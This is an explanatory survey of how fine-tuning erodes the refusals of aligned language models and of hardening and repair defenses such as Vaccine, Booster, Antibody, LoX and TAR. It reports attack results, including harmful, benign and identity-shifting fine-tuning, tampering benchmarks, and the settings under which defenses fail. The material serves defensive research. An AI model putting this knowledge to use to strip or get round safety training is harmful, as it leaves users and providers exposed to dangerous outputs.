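# Hardening aligned language models before fine-tuning and restoring their safety afterward

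## How fine-tuning weakens safety and where a defense can act

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word fragment, or token, after another. Companies train most of the models in public use to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or malicious software. After further training, for example to improve its answers to medical questions, a model often starts to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. This can happen even if the new training data contains nothing harmful. Researchers have proposed dozens of remedies. Some, called hardening, change the model before the further training so that its refusals survive. Others, called repair, edit the model's weights (the numbers it consists of) afterward to restore its refusals.

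### From raw text to a deployed model

A model built for a particular job goes through four steps. In pretraining, a developer trains it on a very large body of text, from which it learns both general knowledge and harmful material. In safety training, the developer shows it harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually also rewards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. The result is an aligned model, which helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. Fine-tuning then trains the aligned model on a smaller dataset for a task or domain, and deployment makes it available to users.

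Safety can weaken in the third step because the training objective does not protect refusals. Each fine-tuning example consists of a prompt xᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. If θ is the aligned model's weights, training searches for a change Δθ that minimizes the sum of −log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ) over all examples, which means making the target answers as probable as possible. No term in that sum concerns refusals, so the objective does not penalize a change that fits the new data but damages refusals.

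Fine-tuning can adjust every weight, but a very common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA in place of W. Because B and A hold far fewer numbers than W, training takes fewer computing resources and a company can store a separate pair for every customer.

Many of the defenses also rely on a finding about activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes from a prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations left chat models largely unable to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

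### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Several groups reported in the fall of 2023 that fine-tuning could undo safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that even fine-tuning on data with no harmful content, called benign fine-tuning, could do this. They fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass over ordinary datasets. They used Alpaca and Dolly, which are general collections of instructions and answers, with both models, and LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images, only with Llama.

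The test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5. The system prompt was the same before and after fine-tuning, so that only the training differed. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful rating.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
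| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama runs followed Meta's recommended settings, so careless training does not explain the result. Larger weight updates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further, but extra passes over the data did not reliably do so. In both models, refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Harmful fine-tuning, which uses data containing compliant answers to harmful requests, did far more damage. A hundred such examples raised the same measure to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama.

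Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful test prompts it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Fine-tuning on Dolly instead raised the share to 66.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6% with Alpaca and to 73.6% with Dolly.

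These were harsh runs, though, with five passes over the data and weight updates two and a half times the size that Qi and colleagues used for Llama. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a company would probably notice if it tested its model at all. The LoRA runs are closer to commercial practice. The LoRA-trained Llama answered only 2.4% of the harmful prompts after 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000. This is arguably more worrying, because its MMLU score was still 65.3% and the model seems to work normally. Qwen answered only 9.1% after the same training.

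Extra refusal training beforehand did not solve this when Guo and colleagues tested it. They trained one version of Llama on 256 refusal examples and another on about 10,000, and neither then answered any of the harmful test prompts. After full fine-tuning on a hundred Alpaca examples, the two versions answered 85.7% and 59.6% of those prompts. With LoRA they answered 24.5% and 11.0%, compared with 2.4% for the model that had no extra refusal training. A perfect safety score before fine-tuning is evidently a poor predictor of how much safety will remain afterward.

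Choosing the data carefully helps only somewhat. When the same group fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose training signal least resembled that of harmful data, the model still answered 52.7% of the harmful prompts, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Some tasks seem fairly safe. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which gentle LoRA training on SST2, a dataset for classifying sentences as positive or negative, barely changed how often the model gave harmful answers.

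### What changes inside the model

A survey by Huang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tracks three quantities that help sort the defenses. Its experiments start from the version of Llama-2-7B without Meta's safety training. The researchers needed to know exactly which refusals the model had learned, so they did the safety training themselves on 1,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 1,000 examples, mostly from SST2, with a varying share of harmful question-and-answer pairs mixed in.

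Two of the quantities are losses, which are low when the model gives a set of answers high probability. As the share of harmful data grew, the loss on the safety data rose, so refusals became less probable. The researchers tracked the loss on harmful answers over the course of training instead of across different mixtures. Training on harmful data steadily lowered this loss, including on harmful examples the model had never seen, which is why a small number of bad examples can make a model answer harmful requests on so many topics. Training on SST2 alone slightly raised the loss on harmful answers.

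The third quantity, embedding drift, is the distance between the outputs of the model's attention layers before and after fine-tuning, measured on the same safety examples. It also grew with the share of harmful data. Accuracy on SST2 hardly changed whatever that share was, so a provider who checks only the customer's task would see nothing wrong.

Huang and colleagues match the defenses to these quantities. One group, which includes *Vaccine* (2024) and Lisa, tries to keep the loss on safety data low. *Vaccine* is a hardening method that targets drift by training the model to keep refusing when its embeddings are disturbed, while Lisa keeps returning to safety data during fine-tuning. Another group targets the loss on harmful answers. RepNoise tries to erase harmful knowledge before fine-tuning, and Antidote removes harmful parameters afterward. TAR and Booster are hardening methods that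 try to make harmful answers difficult to relearn. The grouping is useful, but the evidence that drift is a cause is thin. Drift and harmfulness rose together in one small model that the researchers had safety-trained themselves, and the survey leaves open whether all harmful fine-tuning produces drift.

Other researchers have studied refusal more directly and found that a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, therefore work with a cone, meaning all the combinations of a few refusal directions with non-negative weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten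 harmful examples and found that less of its activation on harmful prompts lay along the original cone. When they re-estimated the cone from the fine-tuned model, it had also rotated away from its original position. Harmful answers became more frequent as both changes increased.

Guo and colleagues studied fine-tuning on harmless data and concluded that the refusal signal mostly survives but something else outweighs it. In their fine-tuned Llama, words of refusal still gained strength from layer to layer, but words of compliance gained more. Copying the last layer's activation from the aligned model restored 96.9% of the gap between refusing and complying. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the last layer's activation almost determines the next token by itself. Their recovery experiments are better evidence. Ten safety examples brought the share of harmful answers back to 0% after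 fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting each answer with a phrase of refusal, without changing the weights, cut the share from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

The two accounts may describe different kinds of damage, one from harmful data and one from harmless data. The repair needed depends on which account applies. If the model still has the ability to refuse, a small correction might be enough, such as adding a safety vector (the difference between the weights of a safe model and those of an unsafe counterpart).

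*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect both the fragility and the quick recovery. It derives how one training step changes the probability p that a model's answer will be aligned. The change combines a driving force from the new data with a rebound force from the model's own habits. In the simplest version of the formula, the rebound force is −p·C⁺ + (1 − p)·C⁻, where C⁺ and C⁻ measure how narrowly the model concentrates on a few tokens when its answer will be aligned or unaligned. A common factor, p(1 − p), scales both forces. A model that nearly always refuses, and nearly always in the same words, has a high p and a high C⁺, so the rebound pushes it away from refusal. Earlier safety training also changes the model's probabilities in a way that strengthens the driving force when safety data returns, and in the paper's experiments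 realignment was faster the second time. The derivation assumes that the influence of training examples on one another stays roughly stable, which is more plausible for short fine-tuning than for long.

### Where a defense can act

Defenses differ in when they act. A few begin in pretraining, by filtering harmful text out of the data. Hardening happens during safety training, and papers call it an alignment-stage defense. Fine-tuning-stage defenses change the later training by filtering the data, mixing in refusals, or keeping the weights close to those of the aligned model. Repair happens after fine-tuning, and papers call it a post-fine-tuning or post-hoc defense.

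Fine-tuning-stage methods help, but they don't fully preserve safety. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised the share of answers rated most harmful from 5.5% to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 refusal examples into the data, the share was 19.7%. Using 1,000 refusals did no better, at 22.1%. Filters that remove harmful training data also make mistakes. One moderation model that the Georgia Tech group tested missed 7.7% of the harmful data and removed 3.6% of the harmless data. Even a perfect filter would not help with benign fine-tuning, where there is no harmful data to remove.

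Huang and colleagues give two reasons not to repeat safety training after every fine-tuning run: the safety dataset is usually large, so the cost would recur with each customer, and the extra training may reduce the performance that the customer paid for. The recovery from ten examples suggests that the first reason is weaker than it looks, at least for accidental damage. The second reason still stands, because Guo and colleagues tested their recovered models on general exams, which didn't measure performance on a customer's own task. Most of the exam scores held up, but one fell by more than ten points.

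The defenses available to each party depend on who holds the weights. In a fine-tuning service, a provider trains its own model on a customer's data and keeps the result on its own servers. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider does the expensive safety training once, runs a light LoRA pass for each customer, and in effect assumes that the refusals will survive. The customer controls only the data, while the provider can filter that data, choose the training method, and test and repair the finished model before deploying it. The provider also has a strong motive to do so, because any harmful answer comes from its own servers and it may be liable.

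Anyone can download an open-weight model and change its parameters, so its publisher loses all control over later training once it is released. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that hardening is therefore the only one of these three later kinds of defense that stays relevant, since it is already in the weights. Repair is still useful to some downloaders. For example, a hospital that adapts an open model for its staff has good reason to repair the model's safety afterward. But the publisher cannot make a downloader do this, and someone who removed the refusals on purpose will not restore them.

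### Measuring safety and ability

The harmful score is the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier, and lower is safer. It has other names, most often "attack success rate", and the method of judging varies between papers. Some use a moderation model. Others have GPT-4 rate answers on a five-point scale, as Qi and colleagues did, counting only answers rated 5 as harmful. Others search for stock refusal phrases and count every answer without one as harmful, so gibberish raises the score. The same score may therefore mean quite different things in different papers, and comparisons are safest within a single study.

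StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1, where a high score means full and useful compliance with a harmful request. A language model judges whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score still depends on which version of the judge is used. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct after deliberate attacks, Hossain and colleagues obtained an average of 0.85 with one version and 0.76 with another.

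Utility is performance on ordinary tasks, including the task the model was fine-tuned for. Most papers on fine-tuning services report accuracy on the customer's task, while TamperBench uses MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices per question. A safety score means little without a utility score, since a ruined model can look safe. After deliberate attacks, the small Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, yet the two refused about equally often. The small model scored lower because it was worse at giving harmful help. High StrongREJECT scores can also mislead. Attacks chosen only to maximize Qwen3-8B's score cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, and it is doubtful that such a model could help anybody do harm.

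### Accidents and deliberate removal

A company that fine-tunes a model on its support tickets wants to know how ordinary data and settings usually affect refusals. A fair sample of realistic training runs can answer this average-case question. An attacker who wants to remove the refusals can try many datasets and settings and keep whichever works best. A defense against attackers therefore has to be judged by its worst case, because it fails if even one attempt succeeds.

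TamperBench gives a rough measure of the difference between deliberate attacks and harmless fine-tuning. For each model and type of attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 training configurations and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than a tenth. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any added defense, the deliberate attacks averaged 0.85 and the harmless training runs 0.35. Companies do not search for the most damaging settings, as this benchmark did, so even 0.35 probably overstates the harm from a typical accident.

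A dishonest customer of a fine-tuning service falls in between. The customer can design the data but can't choose the training method, and the provider can inspect the model afterward. Even so, in experiments by Qi and colleagues, ten harmful examples sent through OpenAI's service raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on their measure of harmfulness from 1.8% to 88.8%.

The same test result can therefore be useful to one user and nearly useless to another. A hardening method that preserved refusals in 19 of 20 ordinary fine-tuning runs would be a real help to businesses that adapt open models in good faith. It would do little for a publisher worried about misuse, because one person could find the run that removes refusals and post the resulting weights for others to use.

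## Training safety to withstand small perturbations

Ordinary safety training makes refusals probable at one exact setting of the weights, but not necessarily at the nearby settings that fine-tuning moves the model to. Several hardening methods try to fix this by disturbing the model slightly during safety training and teaching it to refuse anyway. Vaccine disturbs the embeddings, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, while Booster disturbs the weights. A later method, LoX, needs no training and strengthens a finished model with matrix arithmetic.

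### Disturbing the embeddings

Vaccine adds a second pass to every step of safety training. In the first pass, it runs the model on harmful prompts paired with safe answers and computes the loss on those answers. It then finds the small change to each layer's embeddings that would raise this loss fastest. In the second pass, it runs the same examples with those changes applied and updates the weights to keep the loss low despite them. The changes are applied only during training, so the finished model runs at its normal speed.

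*Vaccine* writes this as a min-max problem:

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w, ε), yᵢ)

In this formula, w stands for the model's weights, xᵢ is a harmful prompt, yᵢ is its safe answer and L is the loss. The model f adds a disturbance εₗ to the output of each layer l, and ρ caps the combined size of these disturbances. Finding the worst disturbance exactly would take a lot of computation, so Vaccine treats the loss as linear near the current embeddings. The worst disturbance is then εₗ = ρ·gₗ/‖g‖, where gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's embeddings and g is all those gradients joined into one vector. Layers that affect the loss more get a larger share of the disturbance.

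The second pass roughly doubled the time per training step for Llama-2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, and added about 0.1 GB of memory, but a provider incurs this overhead only once. The computed direction worked better than random noise. At one setting, it gave a harmful score of 49.0% with 93.6% accuracy on SST2, the sentiment task, while random noise strong enough to lower the harmful score to 53.6% cut accuracy to 69.6%.

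The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, with safety training on BeaverTails and then LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, mostly from SST2. When 5% of these examples were harmful, the harmful score was 52.6% after plain safety training and 42.8% with Vaccine, which also lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 93.0%. When 20% were harmful, the scores were 60.0% and 56.6%, so the benefit shrank from 9.8 points to 3.4. These gains are modest, and the Vaccine model was not very safe even after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, when it scored 42.4%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Vaccine lowered the harmful score only from 68.4% to 65.0%.

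Part of the weakness came from perturbing too many layers. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) perturbed Llama-2-7B's layers starting from the first and varied how many they included. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.6%, with about 20 layers, and rose to 23.8% with all 32. The last ten or so layers also had small gradients on harmful question-and-answer pairs, which suggested using gradient size to choose layers instead of trying every combination.

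T-Vaccine, from Liu and colleagues, measures the size of each layer's gradient on a batch of harmful examples. Unlike Vaccine, it therefore needs some harmful answers as well as safe ones, and Liu and colleagues used 200 harmful answers. At each training step, the method draws eight layers at random, favoring those with large gradients, and perturbs and updates only these. It recalculates each layer's odds of being drawn at regular intervals.

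After fine-tuning on 1,000 SST2 examples, 10% of them harmful, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 30.9% with plain safety training beforehand, 23.8% with Vaccine and 15.0% with T-Vaccine. Accuracy was 95.0%, 92.0% and 92.4%, respectively. T-Vaccine's improvement over Vaccine was larger on GSM8K, where the harmful score fell from 34.3% to 18.0% and accuracy was 14.0% for both. T-Vaccine also reduced peak memory from 34.3 GB to 23.5 GB, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

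T-Vaccine did no better than perturbing the first 20 layers, so the safety gain seems to come from leaving the last layers alone, and the random selection of layers seems mostly to save memory. T-Vaccine also made little difference on Qwen2-7B, where plain safety training already worked well, scoring 2.6% against T-Vaccine's 2.4%.

Vaccine scored 23.8% in this experiment but 48.2% in its original paper, for the same model, task and share of harmful data. The two experiments used different safety data and training schedules, and these differences evidently matter more than the choice between the two defenses.

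### Making a harmful training step less effective

Vaccine prepares the model for damage to its refusals without looking at the data that causes the damage. The Georgia Tech group behind it took a more direct approach in a second method. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one step of training on harmful data, measure how much the model improves at giving harmful answers, and penalize that improvement. During safety training, Booster minimizes

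f(w) + λ·[h(w) − h(w − α·∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

where f is the safety loss and h is the harmful loss, meaning the loss on harmful answers. The last term is the harmful loss after a step of length α in the direction that lowers it fastest. The bracket is therefore the fall in harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

Suppose one simulated step on harmful data reduces a model's harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.4. With the weight λ at its default of 5, this reduction of 0.6 adds 3.0 to the total loss that training minimizes. If the step reduces another model's loss only from 2.0 to 1.9, the reduction of 0.1 adds 0.5. Training therefore favors the second model, which learns less from harmful data.

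Booster's penalty depends on how far the harmful loss falls, not on where it starts. A fall from 1.0 to 0.9 gets the same penalty as one from 2.0 to 1.9, so the safety loss has to keep harmful answers improbable. In the experiments, Booster's model began fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than the plainly trained model, but its loss fell more slowly and was higher after 2,000 steps. TAR, a method from the same period, is instead designed to keep the harmful loss high after a simulated attack. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar term, their models collapsed into repeating a single word.

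Each Booster step computes the gradients of the safety loss, the harmful loss, and the harmful loss after the simulated step. An exact calculation would also need second derivatives, which Booster drops to reduce computation. With Booster, safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and used 57.9 GB of memory instead of 49.3 GB.

The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a mixture of SST2 and harmful data from BeaverTails. Safety training used 5,000 safe examples, and Booster also used 5,000 harmful ones.

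| Share of harmful examples | Plain safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 44.1% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

When the data included harmful examples, plain safety training and Booster led to nearly the same accuracy on SST2 (93.1% and 93.2% with 10% harmful data). On purely harmless data, Booster's accuracy was much higher, at 92.9% against 81.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that plain safety training had taught the model to refuse even harmless requests. With 10% harmful data, Booster reduced the harmful score by an even larger proportion on newer models, from 64.3% to 11.2% for Gemma2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2-7B. But with no harmful data, the harmful score stayed low after plain safety training, so these runs don't show whether Booster protects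 against benign fine-tuning.

Booster also needs careful tuning. With λ at 20, the harmful score on the same task was 5.2%, but at 100 it was 77.2%. Lengthening the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the score from 8.3% to 72.4%. Using 50 harmful examples in the simulation gave a score of 5.1%, while using 20 gave 54.0%, which is worse than no defense. A provider would have to find good settings by running trial attacks on its own model, and those settings might not suit the data that customers later send.

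### Adding control over the fine-tuning

Booster's penalty can also be read as a measure of how flat the harmful loss is around the model's current weights. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) starts from this reading. It defines sharpness as the harmful loss at the current weights minus the lowest harmful loss within a distance ρ of them, and trains the model toward low sharpness. It estimates that lowest loss by taking one normalized step downhill, which gives the same bracketed term as in Booster.

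Antibody changes the hardening by varying the weight on the flatness term from step to step. The weight is zero when the ordinary safety update already flattens the harmful loss enough, and otherwise just large enough to guarantee a set decrease. Antibody also adds a term that trains the model to give a stock refusal after a simulated harmful step.

Only part of Antibody is hardening. The rest acts during fine-tuning, when it weights each example in a batch by comparing the probability the model assigns to the customer's answer with the probability it assigns to a stock refusal. Suppose a batch holds two examples. In one, the solution to a math problem is nine times as probable as a refusal. In the other, a harmful answer is exactly as probable as a refusal. At the default setting, the math example gets a weight of 0.9 and the harmful one 0.1, so the harmful example contributes little to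 the update.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 GSM8K examples, 20% of them harmful. The harmful score was 23.9% after plain safety training, 9.1% with Booster and 1.2% with Antibody, while math accuracy was 10.9%, 16.3% and 15.1% respectively. They also added the parts of Antibody one at a time. The harmful score was 13.0% with the flatness term alone, 4.4% once the weighting of examples was added, and 1.2% with the stock-refusal term as well. The flatness term alone was thus no better than Booster. The experiment did not test the flatness and stock-refusal terms together without the weighting, though these two terms are the only parts of Antibody that a publisher of open weights could use.

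A fine-tuning service can use the whole Antibody method, but combining Booster with the fine-tuning-stage defense Lisa is simpler. With Llama, the combination averaged 1.8% over three tasks, compared with 1.3% for Antibody. With Gemma-2-9B, the combination was safer, at 2.7% against 4.7%. Antibody preserved more task accuracy with Llama, 65.2% against 62.6%, but its safety training took 5.8 hours instead of 1.0, and each customer's run took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

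The same experiments cast doubt on some of the earlier results. Nguyen and colleagues found that the datasets in previous work overlapped, so the same material could appear in safety training, in the harmful fine-tuning data and in the test. When they used three separate datasets, Booster still lowered the average harmful score over four tasks, from 33.6% with plain safety training to 19.0%, but Vaccine raised it to 40.9%. These researchers were promoting a rival method, but bias alone is unlikely to explain the results, because Booster did well despite being a closer rival than Vaccine.

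### Combining the two kinds of disturbance

A single training step can perturb both embeddings and weights, since they are separate targets. Huang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with only 500 safety examples. Averaged over five fine-tuning dataset sizes, the harmful score was 62.1% with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both. Accuracy on SST2 fell from 94.1% with Booster to 93.4% with both. The combination helped a little but required a fourth pass per step.

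In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) returned to the idea with a method called VaccineBooster. They measured how often a model refuses separately from how harmful its answers are. A single harmfulness score can hide the difference between a fine-tuned model that stops refusing but writes answers with little harmful material and one that refuses half of all requests but answers the rest in dangerous detail.

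They hardened Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safe examples, using 1,000 harmful ones for the simulated step. They then fine-tuned it for one pass over 500 harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool rated the answers, with lower scores meaning safer content.

| Method | Moderation score | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding disturbance only | 0.411 | 30% |
| Weight disturbance only | 0.401 | 50% |
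| Both | 0.315 | 20% |

All three models had refused every request before the fine-tuning. Afterward, the hybrid produced the safest content but refused the least often, and the model trained with the weight disturbance alone refused the most often. Akram and colleagues suggest that disturbing the embeddings mainly affects what the model writes, while disturbing the weights mainly preserves refusals. Doubling the strength of the embedding disturbance in the hybrid lowered the moderation score from 0.329 to 0.221, which gives some support to the claim about embeddings.

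The second half is close to guesswork. The test had ten prompts, so the difference between 20% and 50% is three answers. A repeat run of the same hybrid refused 40%. The experiment didn't include a model with plain safety training for comparison, and it didn't measure utility because the data contained no ordinary task.

The settings raise further doubt because Akram and colleagues gave the Booster penalty a weight of 0.001, whereas Huang and colleagues used 5 and found that lowering it to 0.1 removed most of the benefit. The model with "weight disturbance only" may therefore have differed little from one with plain safety training. Akram and colleagues present the trade-off as an observed pattern that needs a larger test. Their more lasting contribution is reporting refusals and content separately.

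### Extending the safety update without training

All of these methods require a new round of safety training, which is an added expense for a model that has already been through one. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank extrapolation, instead uses the weights from before and after safety training, which a developer already has. The difference between them, Δ, is a safety vector, and LoX moves the model further along the most important part of it.

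To find this part, the method applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces ordered by size. It keeps the k largest pieces, P(Δ), and sets the new weights to

W₀ + Δ + α·P(Δ)

where W₀ is the weights before safety training. To choose k, Perin and colleagues looked for the smallest number of pieces that, added to W₀ alone, reproduced the aligned model's harmful score to within one percentage point. Six were enough for Llama-2-7B, whose weight matrices have thousands. With α at 1.25, those six pieces end up at 2.25 times their original size and the rest stay as they were.

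Perin and colleagues had first measured how fine-tuning affects these directions by giving four copies of the model different amounts of safety training and fine-tuning each on GSM8K. In every copy, fine-tuning reduced the safety directions' share of the total change in weights. The copies in which this share shrank least also lost the least safety. LoX enlarges the safety part before fine-tuning so that more of it remains afterward.

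The table shows harmful scores for Llama-2-7B, which Perin and colleagues had trained for safety on 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between answers. These tests include benign fine-tuning on general instruction data, unlike those of Booster and Antibody.

| Fine-tuning data | Content | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | harmless | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | harmless | 32% | 9% |
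| Dolly | harmless | 52% | 7% |
| Identity Shifting | casts the model as fully obedient | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Pure Bad | all harmful | 63% | 9% |

LoX requires no further training and had little effect on utility. Math accuracy was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it, and the helpfulness rating after training on Dolly rose slightly, from 2.07 to 2.23.

LoX's results did not carry over well to other models. When Llama-2-7B had received only 22,500 safety examples, LoX reduced the harmful score after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 69% to 56%, but raised it after Identity Shifting from 69.3% to 81.3%. With Mistral-7B, LoX lowered the score after Alpaca by three points at either amount of safety training, although the Identity Shifting scores fell sharply. One of the Mistral models also began to produce nonsense at the usual α, so Perin and colleagues lowered it to 0.5. LoX can only amplify what safety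 training has put into the weights, and it seems to need a lot of that training first.

Perin and colleagues also mapped how the harmful score changes as the model's weights move in two directions, one given by the LoX change and the other by typical fine-tuning. The original aligned model sat in a narrow valley, and fine-tuning on harmless data could push it into an unsafe region. LoX moved the model to a wide, flat safe area, where it remained after the same fine-tuning. The map covers only two directions out of billions, but it fits the results. It also suggests that a long enough fine-tuning run will still push the model out of the flat area.

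### Why one small step is not thousands

Booster's penalty limits how much the first fine-tuning step lowers the harmful loss, but the reductions from later steps add up. Even if each step lowered the loss by only 0.01, a harmful loss of 2.0 would drop to 1.0 after 100 steps, and a typical run in these experiments had about 2,000. Later steps may also lower the loss by more than that, because by then the model has moved away from the region that safety training flattened. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about their own hardening, and they added a defense during fine-tuning for this reason.

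The optimizer may make this worse. AdamW, which the Booster and Antibody experiments use, scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. When most of the data is harmless, the harmless examples set that scale, so weak harmful gradients produce only small updates. When all of the data is harmful, the weak gradients set the scale themselves, and AdamW largely cancels the advantage of keeping them small. This may be one reason these defenses work best when harmful examples are rare.

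Huang and colleagues' own results show that Booster's protection wears off. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on increasing amounts of SST2 data, always with 10% harmful examples. Each run made 20 passes over the data in batches of ten, which determines its number of steps.

| Training examples | Steps | Plain safety training | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7% | 8.3% |
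| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3% | 50.9% |

The number of distinct harmful examples also grew here, from 50 to 250, so the extra steps may not be the only cause. Nguyen and colleagues isolated the effect of steps by keeping the data fixed and raising the number of passes over it from 10 to 100, or from about 600 steps to 6,000. Booster's harmful score still climbed steeply, while full Antibody's stayed below 10%. Higher learning rates, which make each step larger, had a similar effect on Booster, and at a high enough rate Antibody also began to fail.

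Booster's weakest result fits this pattern. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the harmful score only from 40.7% to 36.7%. That run made 100 passes over 700 examples, or 7,000 steps. LoX has a similar limit. On GSM8K, it stopped helping at the highest learning rate Perin and colleagues tried, and after the second pass the LoX model was less safe than the ordinary one.

These methods can't easily be strengthened by simulating a larger perturbation, because they rely on the loss being approximately linear near the current weights or embeddings, and that approximation gets worse with distance. Booster broke down when its simulated step was five times longer. Vaccine tolerated a larger perturbation, but its accuracy on SST2 fell from 94.4% at the lowest strength to 89.0% at the highest. TAR instead simulates many harmful steps in sequence, which takes far more compute.

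A fine-tuning service can partly work around this limit by keeping the learning rate and the number of steps within the range where the hardening works, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't control the settings other people use to fine-tune it.

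## Training against simulated fine-tuning

A developer can harden a model against a long simulated attack instead of one small step. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for many steps, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. The developer then updates the original weights so that the next copy is safer after fine-tuning. Repeating this hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on which attacks the developer simulates.

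### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted to publish models that people could adapt to useful tasks but that would be no better than a network with random weights as a starting point for learning a particular harmful task. An attacker might still be able to train the model to do the harmful task, but would gain nothing by using it instead of starting from scratch.

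Their training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), consists of two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop then updates the original weights to minimize

L_useful(θ) − (1/K) Σₖ L_harmful(θₖ)

where θ is the original weights and θₖ is the copy's weights after k steps. The first term preserves performance on a useful task, and the second raises the attacker's loss along the whole simulated run. MLAC also trains the simulated attacker, including its learning rate, so the attacks improve along with the defense.

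Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The useful task was identifying each person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because, with the original pronouns, even a random network learned the blocked task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples. They then attacked the hardened model, trying 50 combinations of settings per attack and repeating the search six times. The hardened model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a random network did, but still learned to identify professions well.

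Simulating 16 steps was enough for this, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000. An older method that simulates no steps had no visible effect, so the simulation seems to matter. But the experiment blocked only one task, known in advance, in a tiny model that chose between labels. A chatbot can give harmful answers on many subjects and in many wordings.

### How TAR works

Tampering attack resistance (TAR) extends the idea to large language models. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) used it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to restrict weapons-related knowledge and to preserve refusals.

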